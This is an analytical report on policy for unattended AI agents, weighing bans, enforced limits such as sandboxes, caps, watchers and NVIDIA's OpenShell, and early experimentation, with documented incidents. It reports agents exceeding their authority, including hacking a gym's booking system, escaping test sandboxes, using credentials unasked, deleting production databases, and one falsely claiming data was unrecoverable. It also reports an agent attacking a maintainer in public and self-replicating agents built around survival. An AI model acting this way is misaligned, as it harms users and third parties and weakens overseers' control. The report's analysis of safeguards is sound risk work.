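Society already lets much software act without human approval. Smart thermostats adjust the heating on their own, and trading programs buy and sell without a person confirming each order. If that is acceptable, a ban on autonomous agents seems to need a reason beyond the lack of human approval.

The usual reply is that older automation follows rules someone wrote, so its owner can know what it might do. NDTV Profit's *The Next Big Crisis Will Be Caused By An AI Agent* distinguishes rule-based trading programs, which stay within parameters that traders set, from machine-learning systems, which can trade on logic their operators neither specified nor fully understand. An agent that writes its own code goes further, because the range of its actions isn't fixed in advance.

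This is a good reason to treat such agents differently, but unpredictability isn't the only danger of automation. Mitchell and colleagues recall a false alarm in 1980, when American computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were coming. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared separate warning systems and found the error. The computers weren't writing new code, so the incident supports requiring human approval before any irreversible action, whatever kind of software proposes it. It is much weaker support for banning one kind of agent.

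### Harms the ban would miss

Most of the failures described so far can happen without a fully autonomous agent. A multi-step agent with a fixed set of tools can move the wrong appointment, email the wrong price to 400 customers, or follow a command hidden in a web page. Anadolu reports that an Australian man's agent, asked to book him a place in a popular Pilates class, hacked the gym's booking system and cancelled another customer's reservation. That agent counts as fully autonomous under the wide definition if it wrote its own code to do this, but under neither definition if it used only the tools it already had.

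The ban would also not cover some larger risks. NDTV Profit suggests that the next crisis could come from thousands of agents that each work as designed but interact in ways nobody expected. No single agent would need an unintended goal for this to happen, so Bengio's first condition would not be met either.

Defenders of the ban can answer that it is meant to prevent rare, severe harm and is worth having even if it leaves other problems unsolved. Mitchell doesn't treat it as sufficient either. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Coming Age of Agentic AI*, she calls for innovation in guardrails, security and the handling of privacy breaches, and complains that developers release agents without matching advances in these areas. Her programme as a whole therefore answers the objection, but the ban alone does not, because a company could obey it and still sell the practice an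 agent that sends patients the wrong confirmation every night.

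## The case for autonomy inside enforced limits

Other researchers and companies would let an agent act alone as long as the damage it could do is limited, visible and reversible. On this view, the owner of the practice should assume that her mail agent will make mistakes, and ask how much damage it could do in one night, whether she would find out, and whether she could put things right. If she can accept the answers, she can let the agent run overnight.

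Supporters can accept the first premise of the argument for a ban, that developers can't reliably prevent an agent from pursuing something unintended. They dispute the second, because an agent that can't get past its limits can do only as much harm as the limits allow. An opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine adds that an organisation should give an agent more autonomy only as fast as the organisation gets better at monitoring the agent and reversing its actions. This view therefore rules out some agents, including OpenClaw with its default settings on a personal computer.

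### Who holds the view

The widest agreement on giving agents autonomy inside enforced limits appears in a companion report on agents to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026). The consensus has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including AI developers, government institutes and universities. The first of the companion report's ten principles is least privilege, or giving an agent only the access its current task needs. Others cover logs, monitoring, interruption and human oversight.

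Bengio and Russell sit on the steering committee, so people who fear losing control of AI can also support these limits. But the companion report covers malfunction, misuse and attacks. It leaves out the case that most worries Bengio, an agent that works exactly as built and pursues a misaligned goal effectively.

Casper and Mindermann also collect other organisations' positions. The US standards body NIST suggests basing the level of trust in an agent on how it is set up. OWASP, a software security nonprofit, recommends checking tool calls before they run and limiting their rate. OpenAI would block agents from taking some actions and require fresh human authorisation for others, while Google wants permissions to change with the task.

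Li, Li and Li (2026) argue in *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* that an agent's permissions should stay bounded even when it misunderstands its user. Their argument is about design, and they don't claim to have tested it.

Many supporters have a financial interest in this approach. AI laboratories sell agents, which a ban would threaten, and cloud companies sell the software that confines them. That interest is a good reason to discount their claims about how well a product works, but a weaker reason to doubt the basic mechanism, since anyone can check whether a mail server rejects a delete request.

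### Permissions, credentials and sandboxes

The harness or the outside service narrows an agent's permissions by keeping a list of permitted calls and refusing all others. An administrator could set such a list once for older software, but an agent's job changes from hour to hour. Under Google's approach, the practice's agent might have read access to the calendar all night but write access only while handling a request to move an appointment.

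A model or the owner has to turn "settle requests to move appointments" into a list of permitted calls, and Li and colleagues treat this as an open problem. Any errors a model makes in the list become part of the limit, while an owner who writes it herself may grant too much to save time. Even a well-chosen permission can be used wrongly, since an agent allowed to move Martin's appointment can move it to the wrong day.

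A short-lived credential, such as an access token that expires after an hour, limits how long a thief can use it. According to Casper and Mindermann, Google Cloud also ties an agent's credentials to the environment it runs in, so they don't work elsewhere. But the harness has to renew an overnight agent's token while the owner sleeps, so expiry protects the owner much better from theft than from the agent's own mistakes.

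Anthropic argues that a sandbox must restrict an agent's access to both files and the network. An agent with open network access can send out any secret it can read, and one that can change system files may be able to regain network access. OpenAI's Codex agents start with no network access and can edit files only in the current workspace.

A mail agent needs a mailbox, so its sandbox must give it access to one, and the agent can then do anything the mail service permits. The sandbox would keep the agent away from the owner's tax records, but it wouldn't protect her patients from a wrong message. Sandboxes can also have flaws that let agents break out, as OpenAI's agents did.

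### Caps, delays and approvals

A program outside the agent enforces a cap by checking the running total before each message or payment and refusing any call that would exceed the limit. A prepaid balance limits spending in the same way.

A message cap has to cover the whole deployment, because a cap of ten per run permits 480 messages a day if a timer starts 48 runs. An agent that can start other agents may multiply the total again, so Anthropic's Managed Agents software limits how many agents can run at once in a session and how far they can delegate. A cap also doesn't ensure that the most important messages get sent. If the agent uses its ten on trivial replies by eleven o'clock, an urgent one has to wait.

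Delays give people time to stop an action, and backups let them reverse it. A mail program can hold each message for several hours, and a harness can save a copy of the calendar before every change. Google Cloud proposes "undo stacks", which group an agent's actions so that someone can reverse them together. In Martin's case, one click might restore the calendar and remove the false entry from the agent's notes, though it couldn't recall the confirmation. A delay would help only if someone checked the message before it was sent.

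When nobody can guarantee that an action can be reversed, the Infosecurity Magazine article recommends stricter approval, a simulation or staged execution. With staged execution, the email with the wrong price might go to five customers first, and to the other 395 only after someone had checked it.

An approval gate makes the harness pause before certain actions and wait for a person's decision. Some software lets the reviewer edit the action as well as approve or reject it. The deployer has to choose which actions need approval, and irreversible or unusual ones are obvious candidates. When an agent runs overnight and no reviewer is available, those actions wait until morning.

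Too many requests can also make reviewers careless, as both Anthropic and Perplexity acknowledge. Researchers at Google DeepMind expect attackers to exploit this by making an agent show its reviewer a harmless-looking summary. It would be safer for the harness to display the actual message and recipient than the agent's description of them.

### Logs, monitoring and stop mechanisms

A useful log records who started the task, which tools the agent called and with what inputs, and what changed as a result. The agent must not be able to edit it. One framework from IBM links the entries cryptographically so that later tampering can be detected. A log can also contain private data, and the practice's log could amount to a second copy of its patients' emails. Li and colleagues class logs mainly as a way to detect harm and hold people to account, and the owner may not learn until seven that something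 went wrong at two.

Monitoring software checks the agent's activity as it happens and can suspend the agent. Some of its rules are simple, such as a ban on contacting a certain address. Others detect actions at unusual hours, or in unusual volumes or sequences.

*ClawKeeper* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways to protect OpenClaw. Safety rules in a skill are easy to install, but they are instructions, and an attacker can tell the agent to remove them. A plugin inside OpenClaw enforces fixed rules but can miss attacks that its developers didn't foresee. The researchers think the safest option is a "watcher", a separate agent that observes the first one and can halt a risky action or require a person's confirmation.

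The watcher is also an AI agent, so it can miss an attack or block legitimate work. Its judgment is therefore not a strict limit, even though the watcher runs outside the agent it guards. The watcher also gets its information through skills and plugins installed in OpenClaw, so an agent that disabled them might cut off that information.

A stop mechanism should work in the operating system or platform, where the agent can't interfere with it. The "containment ladder" in IBM's framework starts by slowing the agent's tool calls, then isolates sensitive resources, and shuts the agent down permanently only in critical cases. A complete stop also means withdrawing the agent's credentials, ending any agents it has started and cancelling its scheduled jobs. Otherwise the timer would start the practice's agent again at ten the next evening. Stopping an agent may also leave a job half done, with Martin's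 old appointment cancelled and no new one made.

### Formally verified limits

Formal verification proves mathematically that a system obeys a stated rule in every possible case, whereas testing covers only the cases someone tried. Current proposals for agents mostly verify the restrictions around the model rather than the model itself.

NVIDIA offers a "policy prover" that compares an agent's permissions with a boundary set by the operator. It either proves that the permissions stay inside the boundary or finds a specific action that would cross it. Suppose the owner wants the agent never to delete mail. Her policy blocks the delete command, but a connected service still lets the agent empty the archive. The prover could report this violation before the agent runs.

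The proof covers only the permissions in the model of the system. It would miss an undocumented function or a bug in the mail server. The operator also has to express the rule precisely, which isn't possible for a ban on embarrassing messages.

Satya Nitta, who runs the start-up Emergence, makes a more ambitious proposal. In an interview with Verdict's Shivam Mishra, he calls for systems that can "provably and with mathematical certainty" constrain what agents do, check their decisions and govern their use of tools. Emergence is developing this approach commercially and has pilots in the semiconductor industry.

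Nitta cites the company's own simulation, in which groups of agents with the same rules, roles and tools behaved very differently depending on the model. The result supports putting limits outside the model, but it doesn't show that formal methods would have kept the agents within those limits, and Nitta describes the research as early.

### NVIDIA's platform

NVIDIA has built the most prominent set of safeguards that operate outside the agent. According to *OpenShell Redraws the Agent Control Plane* (Ashley, 2026), the company introduced its OpenShell software in March as the part of NemoClaw that enforces limits. In September, after several laboratories had reported escapes from their test environments, NVIDIA made OpenShell part of a wider Open Agent Safety Platform.

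Each agent runs in an OpenShell sandbox, where the core of the operating system restricts its access to files and the network. NVIDIA states that the restrictions also apply to code the agent writes and to programs it starts. Mitchell and colleagues propose banning agents that write and run new code. In OpenShell, an agent could still write any code, but that code would run under the same limits as the agent.

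The agent's network requests go through a separate program called the supervisor, which can let the agent read from a service but block it from making changes there. The supervisor also keeps the real passwords outside the sandbox and supplies them only after a request passes its checks. The agent never has the passwords, so a prompt injection can't make it reveal them. An agent can ask for more access. Salesforce has connected OpenShell to Slack, where people can approve or reject these requests, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Launches Open Platform to Secure Autonomous AI Agents*.

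A second, optional layer called Sentry runs on a separate processor, the BlueField-4. Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* (2026) explains that in one of NVIDIA's server designs this processor sits on the path between the agent and its model. An agent needs the model's output to choose each step, so cutting this path would stop it from choosing the next one. Programs it had already started might continue until the sandbox ended them.

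NVIDIA claims that Sentry can isolate an agent within milliseconds. In October the company added a reference architecture, a blueprint for combining its hardware and software. Help Net Security's *NVIDIA unveils security architecture that can stop AI agents crossing set boundaries* (2026) reports that NVIDIA also claims businesses can withdraw an agent's access within seconds through a ServiceNow product.

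NVIDIA has a clear commercial interest in addressing the risks of agents through engineering, which it sells. OpenShell is free and runs on other companies' processors, but Sentry is available only on NVIDIA's own servers, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Rallies Over 100 Partners For Open Agent Safety Platform Launch*. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Open Agent Safety Platform to restrain rogue AI agents* (2026), NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, opposes broad regulation and argues for better engineering instead.

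More than 100 organisations work with the platform, including Anthropic and Microsoft, though such a list doesn't show how much each uses it. Google, OpenAI and Meta are not on it, which HotHardware attributes to their competition with NVIDIA in chips.

NVIDIA also told Reuters that the platform could have prevented the Hugging Face breach, according to Digital Trends' *Nvidia has a fix for rogue AI agents*. This is plausible, since OpenAI's agents used stolen credentials and network access of the kind OpenShell restricts. But the claim is hypothetical and comes from the vendor.

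### An email agent with four limits

Suppose the owner of the practice lets her overnight agent read everything in the mailbox, send up to 10 messages a day to known contacts, archive messages but not delete them, and spend up to $5 a day. Software outside the agent enforces each limit.

| Permission | What enforces the limit | Worst case in one day | What the limit doesn't cover |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
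| Read all mail | A login that can't change settings | The model receives every message | Private information can end up in a reply |
| Send 10 messages to known contacts | A counter and a fixed address list | 10 wrong messages | What the messages contain |
| Archive but not delete | The mail server refuses delete calls | The whole inbox moves to the archive | The owner may miss something urgent |
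| Spend $5 | A prepaid balance | $5 wasted | Promises to pay that the agent makes by email |

If each message has a 5% chance of being wrong, an agent that sends all ten each day will send one wrong message every two days on average. Even if every message is wrong, it can't send more than ten a day, because the eleventh call fails. It also can't spend more than $5 a day, however poor its judgment. Over a 30-day month, the most it can do is send 300 wrong messages and spend $150.

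The chance of at least one wrong message does depend on the model. By the earlier formula for occasional harm, it is about 40% for p = 0.05 and 1% for p = 0.001. The owner can therefore cap the number of mistakes but cannot guarantee a night without any.

She can't put a similar ceiling on the harm. Let L be the harm done by the worst message the agent could send. Leaving aside any trouble from archived mail, the day's total harm H satisfies

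H ≤ $5 + 10L

and nothing in the configuration limits L. The agent reads everything, so it could send a patient's diagnosis to the patient's employer, if the employer is a known contact. It could accept a supplier's offer of $20,000 worth of equipment, and the practice might owe the money although the agent had spent nothing. Liu and colleagues point out that sensitive messages to unintended contacts have received little attention, because most OpenClaw defences concentrate on the computer itself.

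Even the numerical ceilings depend on details that are easy to get wrong. If the counters reset at midnight, the agent can send ten messages just before midnight and another ten just after, and spend $10 in one night. Resetting them at noon prevents the agent from using two days' limits in one night. The counter should also count recipients, because one email can go to 400 people. The agent must not be able to add to the contact list or create a forwarding rule, which could send out copies of all incoming mail without another tool call. If the model's provider bills the owner separately for each run, the $5 balance doesn't limit that cost.

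She could also hold all messages until seven in the morning. Reading ten drafts would take her about five minutes. She could stop a bad one before anyone received it, but patients would wait a few hours longer for an answer.

### When permitted actions combine

Critics of this approach point out that a series of permitted actions can still do harm. For example, an agent that is allowed to read a person's diagnosis and to write to that person's employer could disclose the diagnosis to the employer. The piece in Infosecurity Magazine concedes that an agent can act with valid permissions and still depart from its purpose. The owner can't check every possible sequence, since 20 permitted actions make 3.2 million sequences of five.

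Supporters answer that limits can apply to combinations too. Casper and Mindermann describe two approaches. After testing groups of agents, Microsoft called for controls on where information may flow. ByteDance's AgentArmor represents an agent's actions as a graph and analyses them as if they were a computer program.

The practice could use a simple version of the first approach by splitting the job. One run would read all the mail but could write only the owner's morning summary. A separate run would handle each reply and receive only that patient's messages and the free appointment times. The run that answers Martin then couldn't reveal another patient's diagnosis, because it would never have received it. The runs would also need separate notes, since information could pass between them through shared ones.

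This works for combinations that someone can identify in advance. It wouldn't prevent a wrong confirmation to Martin, which needs only information about Martin. It is also harder to apply across organisations, and Casper and Mindermann conclude that no single party can contain failures that build up across many agents. A very capable agent might find a harmful sequence that nobody had thought of. Permitting fewer actions would reduce that risk but make the agent less useful.

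### What tight limits cost

On a night with 25 routine requests, the practice's agent would answer ten and leave fifteen unanswered. A new patient isn't a known contact, so they would get no reply, even though new patients may be the ones the practice most wants to answer quickly.

Some limits hardly restrict an agent because its ordinary work rarely reaches them. If the practice normally sends six messages a night, a cap of ten will seldom matter, but it would have stopped the email with the wrong price after ten customers instead of 400.

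NVIDIA (2026) goes further and argues that safeguards can speed up adoption, as they did for the web. Browsers made the web safer by isolating each page from the rest of the computer, which helped online commerce grow. The comparison works for untrusted code, but a mail agent needs access to the mailbox to be useful. Browser isolation also didn't stop people from typing their passwords into fraudulent pages, which is closer to the problem of an agent sending an email that is permitted but wrong.

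Liu and colleagues argue that a separate watcher eases the conflict between safety and the task, because the working agent no longer has to balance the two. Each agent may well do its own job better, but if the watcher blocks a legitimate reply, the patient still doesn't get it.

Supporters also propose widening the limits as an agent proves reliable, but this can take a long time. Suppose the owner checks 300 messages over 30 nights and finds no errors. If errors are independent, an error rate of up to about 1% is still consistent with that record at 95% confidence. At that rate, an agent that reached its cap would send one wrong message every ten days on average with a cap of ten a day, and one every day with a cap of 100. To raise the cap to 100 and keep the same assurance of no more than one error in ten days, she would need about 3,000 messages without an error, which would take 300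 nights at ten a night. The piece in Infosecurity Magazine advises reassessing an agent after any material change to its model, instructions or tools, so a model update during those 300 nights could mean she has to start the count again.

She may gain more by limiting what a message can say. The agent could answer strangers with a fixed text that gives the opening hours and a booking link. At worst, such a message would be a mild nuisance, so she could allow many more than ten a night without waiting for a long track record.

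## The case for experimenting first

The owner of the practice can only build a record of 3,000 error-free messages by letting her agent send messages. Advocates of early release similarly think that people can only learn how agents fail by using them, so developers should release agents widely and add constraints as faults appear. Supporters of enforced limits also want to learn from use, but they want the limits in place from the start, while advocates of early release accept a period in which the limits are missing or incomplete.

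### Why release before the rules are ready

Real use exposes faults that tests miss, partly because it involves many more runs. Suppose a fault appears once in 10,000 runs. A developer who makes 1,000 test runs has about a 10% chance of seeing it. If 100,000 people then run the agent once each, about ten of them will hit the fault.

Real use is also messier than testing. Goldman (2026) reports in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* that Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, tried her OpenClaw agent on a test inbox for weeks without trouble. When she connected it to her real inbox, it lost her instruction to ask first and deleted everything. She had to run to the computer to stop it. Further testing on the small inbox might never have revealed this fault. But she discovered it only when it harmed her, as the ten people in the calculation would.

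Experimenters also argue that failures do the least harm now, while agents are weak. Early in 2026, people panicked over Moltbook, a social network for OpenClaw agents, after screenshots seemed to show agents plotting against humans. Humans had probably prompted many of those posts. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, thought the scare might do some good. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for OpenClaw*, he says he is glad it happened in 2026 and not in 2030, "when AI is actually at the level where it could be scary".

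Rules written early can also lock in the wrong design and favour large firms. Steinberger built his first prototype in an hour in November 2025 by connecting WhatsApp to a coding agent. A rule written for chatbots that October might not have fitted it. If the law had required, say, a $200,000 audit before release, a large laboratory could easily have paid, but Steinberger might never have published his project. US Vice President JD Vance made a similar point at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, when he suggested asking who benefits from a safety rule that a large incumbent requests. He also said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, and the White House has since chosen a voluntary accord with AI companies. This argument works better against detailed rules than against simple ones. A requirement that every agent have a working stop mechanism would fit almost any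 design and cost a small developer little.

Delay also has drawbacks. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm a16z, wrote in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that any slowing of AI "will cost lives". The benefits that users of personal agents describe are more modest. The entrepreneur and investor Peter Diamandis, whom Goldman quotes, wakes up to find that his agent has organised files, drafted project plans and booked travel. A consultant told her that his agent had arranged a dry-cleaning pickup by email and checked the doorbell camera to confirm it. These benefits are real, but delaying them by a few months would do far less harm than delaying a new medicine, so Andreessen's argument doesn't apply to every kind of agent.

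The remaining argument is that rivals won't wait. Steinberger points out that anyone could have built Moltbook, with or without his software. One developer's restraint may therefore achieve little, though a national rule binding all developers would at least restrain domestic rivals. The spread of open software also makes early release harder to reverse. By 26 August 2026, programmers had made about 81,000 forks, or separate copies, of OpenClaw's code, according to GitHub. If Steinberger found a dangerous flaw, he could fix his own version but couldn't make others update theirs.

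### OpenClaw's creator on its risks

Ben Seri of Zafran Security described OpenClaw's appeal in Fortune (2026): "The only rule is that it has no rules." But when newcomers asked Steinberger what a terminal was, he told them, "if you're asking me those questions, you shouldn't use it". They installed it anyway. He told Fridman that "the cat's out of the bag" and promised to make security his next focus.

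He also thinks critics exaggerate, and that running OpenClaw is much like running a coding agent with its permission prompts switched off, which he says every engineer he knows does. The comparison is fair for engineers, who can usually tell what a command will do, but it is less reassuring for the newcomers he tried to turn away.

Steinberger became convinced of the idea's value on a trip to Marrakesh, when he absent-mindedly sent his agent a voice message, although he had built support only for text and images. The agent worked out the file's audio format, converted it, found an OpenAI access key on his computer, and used the key to send the recording to OpenAI for transcription. Then it answered his question. Steinberger was delighted, but the episode also shows the risk, because nobody had asked the agent to use the key or send private data to an outside company. Blocking this in advance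 would have prevented the useful result too, which is why experimenters dislike early limits.

In his first public test, OpenClaw's creator put his agent on the chat service Discord without a sandbox and watched strangers try to hack it. Its only safeguard was an instruction in its prompt to listen to no one but him. The flyingpenguin commentary *OpenClaw Creator Makes Strong Case Against OpenClaw* compares the software to Telnet, an early internet protocol that sent passwords unencrypted.

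Steinberger welcomes the attention of security researchers as free help, and they have found many faults. About five months into the project, he counted 1,142 security reports in *State of the Claw*, roughly 17 a day, with 99 rated "critical". He disputes many of the ratings because they assume setups he advises against. About 60% of the reports were closed. If that share refers to all of them, some 450 were still open, and the backlog had grown by an average of six or seven a day. Many reports appeared to come from AI tools and few included a usable fix, but people still had to check them carefully. Volunteers couldn't keep up alone, so engineers from companies, particularly NVIDIA, helped review them. Experimentation makes software safer only if people can repair faults about as fast as users find them.

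By then Steinberger had already moved to OpenAI, where he wants to build an agent that even his mother can use. In his post announcing the move, he wrote that this would need "a lot more thought on how to do it safely". He seems to favour letting people who understand the risks experiment first, and taking more care before releasing agents to everyone else.

### Agents that pay their own bills

The developer Sigil Wen has taken experimentation further. In February 2026 he announced the Automaton, an agent that should earn enough money to pay for its own computing. His post, which Bankless reproduces, described an AI that "earns its existence, self-improves, and replicates without a human". Conway Research's *Automaton*, the project's public description, explains how it works:

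1. On first start, the software creates a cryptocurrency wallet and obtains an access key for computing services. The person who starts it, its "creator", writes a standing goal.
2. The agent then runs the usual loop of model output and tool calls. It can rent servers, register web addresses and pay for its own model, all without a person approving the payment.
3. As its balance falls, the harness switches it to a cheaper model and drops less important tasks. At zero, it stops.
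4. An agent with money to spare can start a "child" with its own wallet, computer and goal. It can also edit its own source code.

Three laws forbid the agent to harm or deceive people and require it to earn money only through honest work. Every child agent inherits these laws, and the first ranks above the agent's survival. The agent can't edit the file that contains the laws, and the software logs every change the agent makes to the rest of its code. Protecting the file keeps the wording intact, but the laws are still instructions that the agent might not follow.

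They may also be least reliable when the agent is short of money. When its balance is "critical", the agent is supposed to look for "any path to revenue", and by then it is running on a cheaper model. Steinberger warns OpenClaw users against weak models because they are "very gullible" and easy to attack through prompt injection.

Wen presents the project as a safety measure. According to TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026), a summary of an interview with him, he thinks it is better to build such agents openly, where the community can watch them develop, than in private. This is a good reason to publish the code, but he was vague about how the agents make money, saying that those with a profitable strategy keep it private, as traders do. Outsiders can therefore read the code without knowing what the running agents are doing.

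Wen's figures also leave it unclear whether the agents cover their own costs. He claimed that thousands were running, that they used up $1,000 of server credit within minutes, and that he had maxed out his personal credit cards to keep up. At that point he had announced no outside funding and was apparently paying much of the bill himself.

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, replied on X, "Bro, this is wrong." In the post, reproduced in ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates*, he objects to lengthening the "feedback distance" between people and AI, which is roughly how far an AI system can go before people's judgment corrects it. He thinks a longer distance produces "slop" instead of useful work today and, with more powerful AI, would raise the risk of an outcome that people couldn't reverse. EtherWorld's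 *Vitalik Pushes Back on “Sovereign AI” as Web4 Essay Sparks Debate* also reports his point that supposedly sovereign agents still depend on a few central companies for their models. This dependence weakens Wen's claim of independence, but it also means that a model provider could cut such an agent off.

Buterin's objection challenges the central argument for trial and error, which needs someone to notice errors and correct them. In Wen's design, the main correction comes from the agent's bank balance, which alone determines whether the agent keeps running. But a harmful strategy can be profitable. Suppose 990 honest agents just cover their costs and don't multiply, while ten earn money from spam and double in number every month. After seven months there would be 1,280 spam agents.

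COAI Research's *When AI Earns Its Own Existence* describes the Automaton as a step towards "gradual disempowerment", in which people slowly lose influence as AI systems take over economic roles. A few thousand agents funded partly by their developer's credit cards are weak evidence of that. The wider dispute continued in a16z's 2026 podcast *Who Controls AI Acceleration?*, where Buterin debated Guillaume Verdon, founder of the computing company Extropic, on whether anyone can or should steer AI progress.

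### The more cautious version

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more cautious argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread through society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations and laws change slowly. Since nobody can predict the harms well, they prefer policies that help under many possible futures. This approach, which they call resilience, aims to make society better at detecting harm, absorbing it and recovering from it. In practice, this means reporting incidents, protecting whistleblowers, and strengthening computer security and public health against attacks, whether or not the attackers use AI.

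Narayanan and Kapoor share the experimenters' distrust of drastic early rules. They oppose attempts to confine powerful AI to a few companies, partly because everyone who depends on the same few models is exposed to the same weaknesses. But they expect people to remain in control of important work and want companies to use monitoring, narrow permissions and fail-safes, so they don't support releasing unattended agents just to see what happens. They also accept that dangerous uses need regulation and should spread slowly.

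They disagree with Wen most clearly about the role of people. He treats human approval as an obstacle left over from an older internet, whereas they expect supervising AI to become a large part of human work. They are also more hopeful than supporters of a ban that ordinary methods of control will keep up with AI. If its capabilities grew much faster than they expect, society would have less time to recover from one failure before the next, and relying on resilience alone would be a weaker policy.

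### What one engineer did with agents

The port of Bun, a program that runs software written in JavaScript, is one of the most impressive reported benefits of letting agents work at length. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move it from the programming language Zig to Rust, a language that rules out many common memory errors. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* quotes his estimate that a small team would need a full year to port the 535,496 lines of code. During that year the team would have had to stop fixing bugs and adding features. In an account quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), Sumner says that the port took 11 days with AI agents and that he monitored the work himself.

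Sumner can't have checked most of the code by reading it, because the agents converted nearly 49,000 lines a day, or about 100 a minute over an eight-hour day. He relied heavily on Bun's existing tests, which worked equally well for the old and new versions because they were written in neither Zig nor Rust. Few tasks come with such a thorough automatic check, and the practice has no test suite for replies to patients.

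Sumner, the main source, also has an interest in the result. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), he discloses that he works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and that he used an unreleased version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for much of the port. His comparison with a year of human work is an estimate, and no human team did the port to test it. Willison confirmed part of the story in July, when he found the names of 563 Rust source files from the new Bun in his copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. This shows that Anthropic was already shipping the port to users, but not how good the code is.

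Although the new code had passed its tests, outsiders reported memory errors within a day of Sumner's team adopting it. In one case, a basic function read memory that the program had already released. The team later ran 11 rounds of AI security review and set up continuous automated testing with unusual inputs. Experimenters hope the process will go this way, with a fast release, public code and quick repairs.

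Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, was less enthusiastic. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley (2026) remembers Sumner as a newcomer with "beginner energy" who rushed into problems he wasn't ready for, produced mediocre engineering and learned a great deal. Kelley considers that a healthy attitude, particularly in the young. He has a stake in the matter, since Bun was a prominent project written in Zig.

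### When trial and error is sound

Trial and error is a sound policy when failures are visible, limited, reversible and borne by people who accepted the risk. Nobody learns from a failure that goes unnoticed. The lesson comes too late if a single failure can do more harm than all the lessons are worth, or if nobody can undo it.

Consent matters because it affects who decides to run the experiment. Suppose that each month an agent earns its owner $100 and causes $150 of harm on average, of which $20 falls on her. She gains $80, so she has a reason to keep it running, while everyone else loses $130 in total. She could learn a great deal from its failures and still have no financial reason to stop.

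The Bun port met these conditions well during development. Tests exposed many of the failures, Sumner's team could return to the Zig version, and any mistake mostly affected the team itself. The port met them less well once Anthropic shipped it inside Claude Code, because many users wouldn't have known that their copy contained it.

An agent on a spare computer can meet all four conditions, as long as the computer is isolated. The table compares two agents. The first runs on an isolated computer that has no personal files or accounts, a $20 prepaid balance and a connection only to the model. The second can send email, post and buy things on the public internet.

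| Condition | Isolated spare computer | Public internet access |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Visible | The owner can inspect the whole machine in the morning | The harm may be in a stranger's inbox |
| Limited | $20 and whatever the agent made overnight | Depends on its accounts and money; one post can reach thousands |
| Reversible | The owner wipes the disk and starts again | Other people keep copies, and rented servers may keep running |
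| Accepted | Only the owner is at risk | Strangers are at risk without knowing it |

The owner of an isolated machine has a strong case for being left alone to experiment, but many "spare computers" aren't isolated. Yue ran her agent on a separate Mac mini but connected it to her real inbox, so the separate machine did nothing to protect her mail. Her failure was at least visible, and it affected her own inbox.

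Yoav Shoham, a co-founder of AI21 Labs, told Goldman that agents are fine for simple, low-stakes work with a high tolerance for error, such as reading 10,000 websites overnight for interesting information. An agent needs internet access for this, but not an email account or money. An owner can therefore give an agent some internet access while keeping most of the risk from falling on others.

Two cases from February show what can happen when agents have wider access. The Innermost Loop's *Welcome to February 13, 2026* (2026) describes an agent that offered code to a public software project. When a maintainer refused it because the project was for human contributors, the agent publicly accused him of prejudice. He noticed the attack and answered it with a blog post titled "An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me", but he had never agreed to take part in an experiment. In the other case, an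 OpenClaw agent rented a server, started a second agent on it and used cryptocurrency to buy that agent access to a model, without a person approving the purchase. Shutting down the first agent's computer wouldn't necessarily have stopped the second agent.

Experimenters can reply that society never asks for everyone's consent to risk. Drivers, for example, endanger pedestrians every day without each pedestrian's agreement. But cars have number plates and drivers usually have insurance, so an injured pedestrian can find someone to pay. The maintainer had no comparable way to find the owner of the agent that attacked him.

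The owner of the practice could meet the condition more directly by asking for volunteers. If 50 patients agreed to let the agent handle their appointments, she could learn from its mistakes without exposing other patients to them. She would have to restrict the agent to the volunteers' messages and tell them whom to call if a confirmation looked wrong.

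## How often unattended agents cause harm, and how serious it is

Documented cases of agents doing harm fall into three kinds: the agent misreads its instructions, an outsider manipulates it, or it exceeds its authority to reach its goal. Some cases happened in products people were using, and others in tests. Researchers often set traps or switch off safeguards in tests, so a test can show what an agent might do without showing how often it would do it in ordinary use.

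### Agents that misread their instructions

In April 2026 a coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. According to the founder, Jer Crane, whose account is relayed in ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took*, the agent was doing routine work in a test environment when it found a login that didn't match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, which it assumed would affect only the test environment. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage that also disrupted the company's customers.

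The OECD entry, which has an AI-written summary, also lists significant data loss. But the hosting company, Railway, later recovered the data, so the lasting harm was smaller than it first looked. When Crane questioned the agent, it said it had guessed and hadn't checked, which he called a confession. That may well be right, but a model's later explanation is weak evidence of what led it to issue the command.

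Mondaq's *The AI Didn’t Go Rogue. Guardrails Were Never There* blames people and infrastructure rather than the agent. The agent used a credential that had been created only for managing web addresses, but Railway gave every such credential full powers. Railway also kept the backups with the live data and carried out the deletion without asking for confirmation. These criticisms are fair, and a narrower credential would have prevented the deletion. But the agent still made a bad guess, and it took the credential from an unrelated file without being told to. Using that credential is closer to exceeding its authority than to misreading a request.

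Other deletions follow a similar pattern. In July 2025, an agent from the coding platform Replit deleted a live database during a freeze on changes and then wrongly claimed that nobody could restore it, according to AI Investigations, a collection of resources for investigating such cases. The AI Incident Database, which relies on submitted reports, includes a user's account of a Claude Code agent destroying the live infrastructure of DataTalks.Club. Summer Yue's OpenClaw agent deleted her inbox after losing the instruction to ask first.

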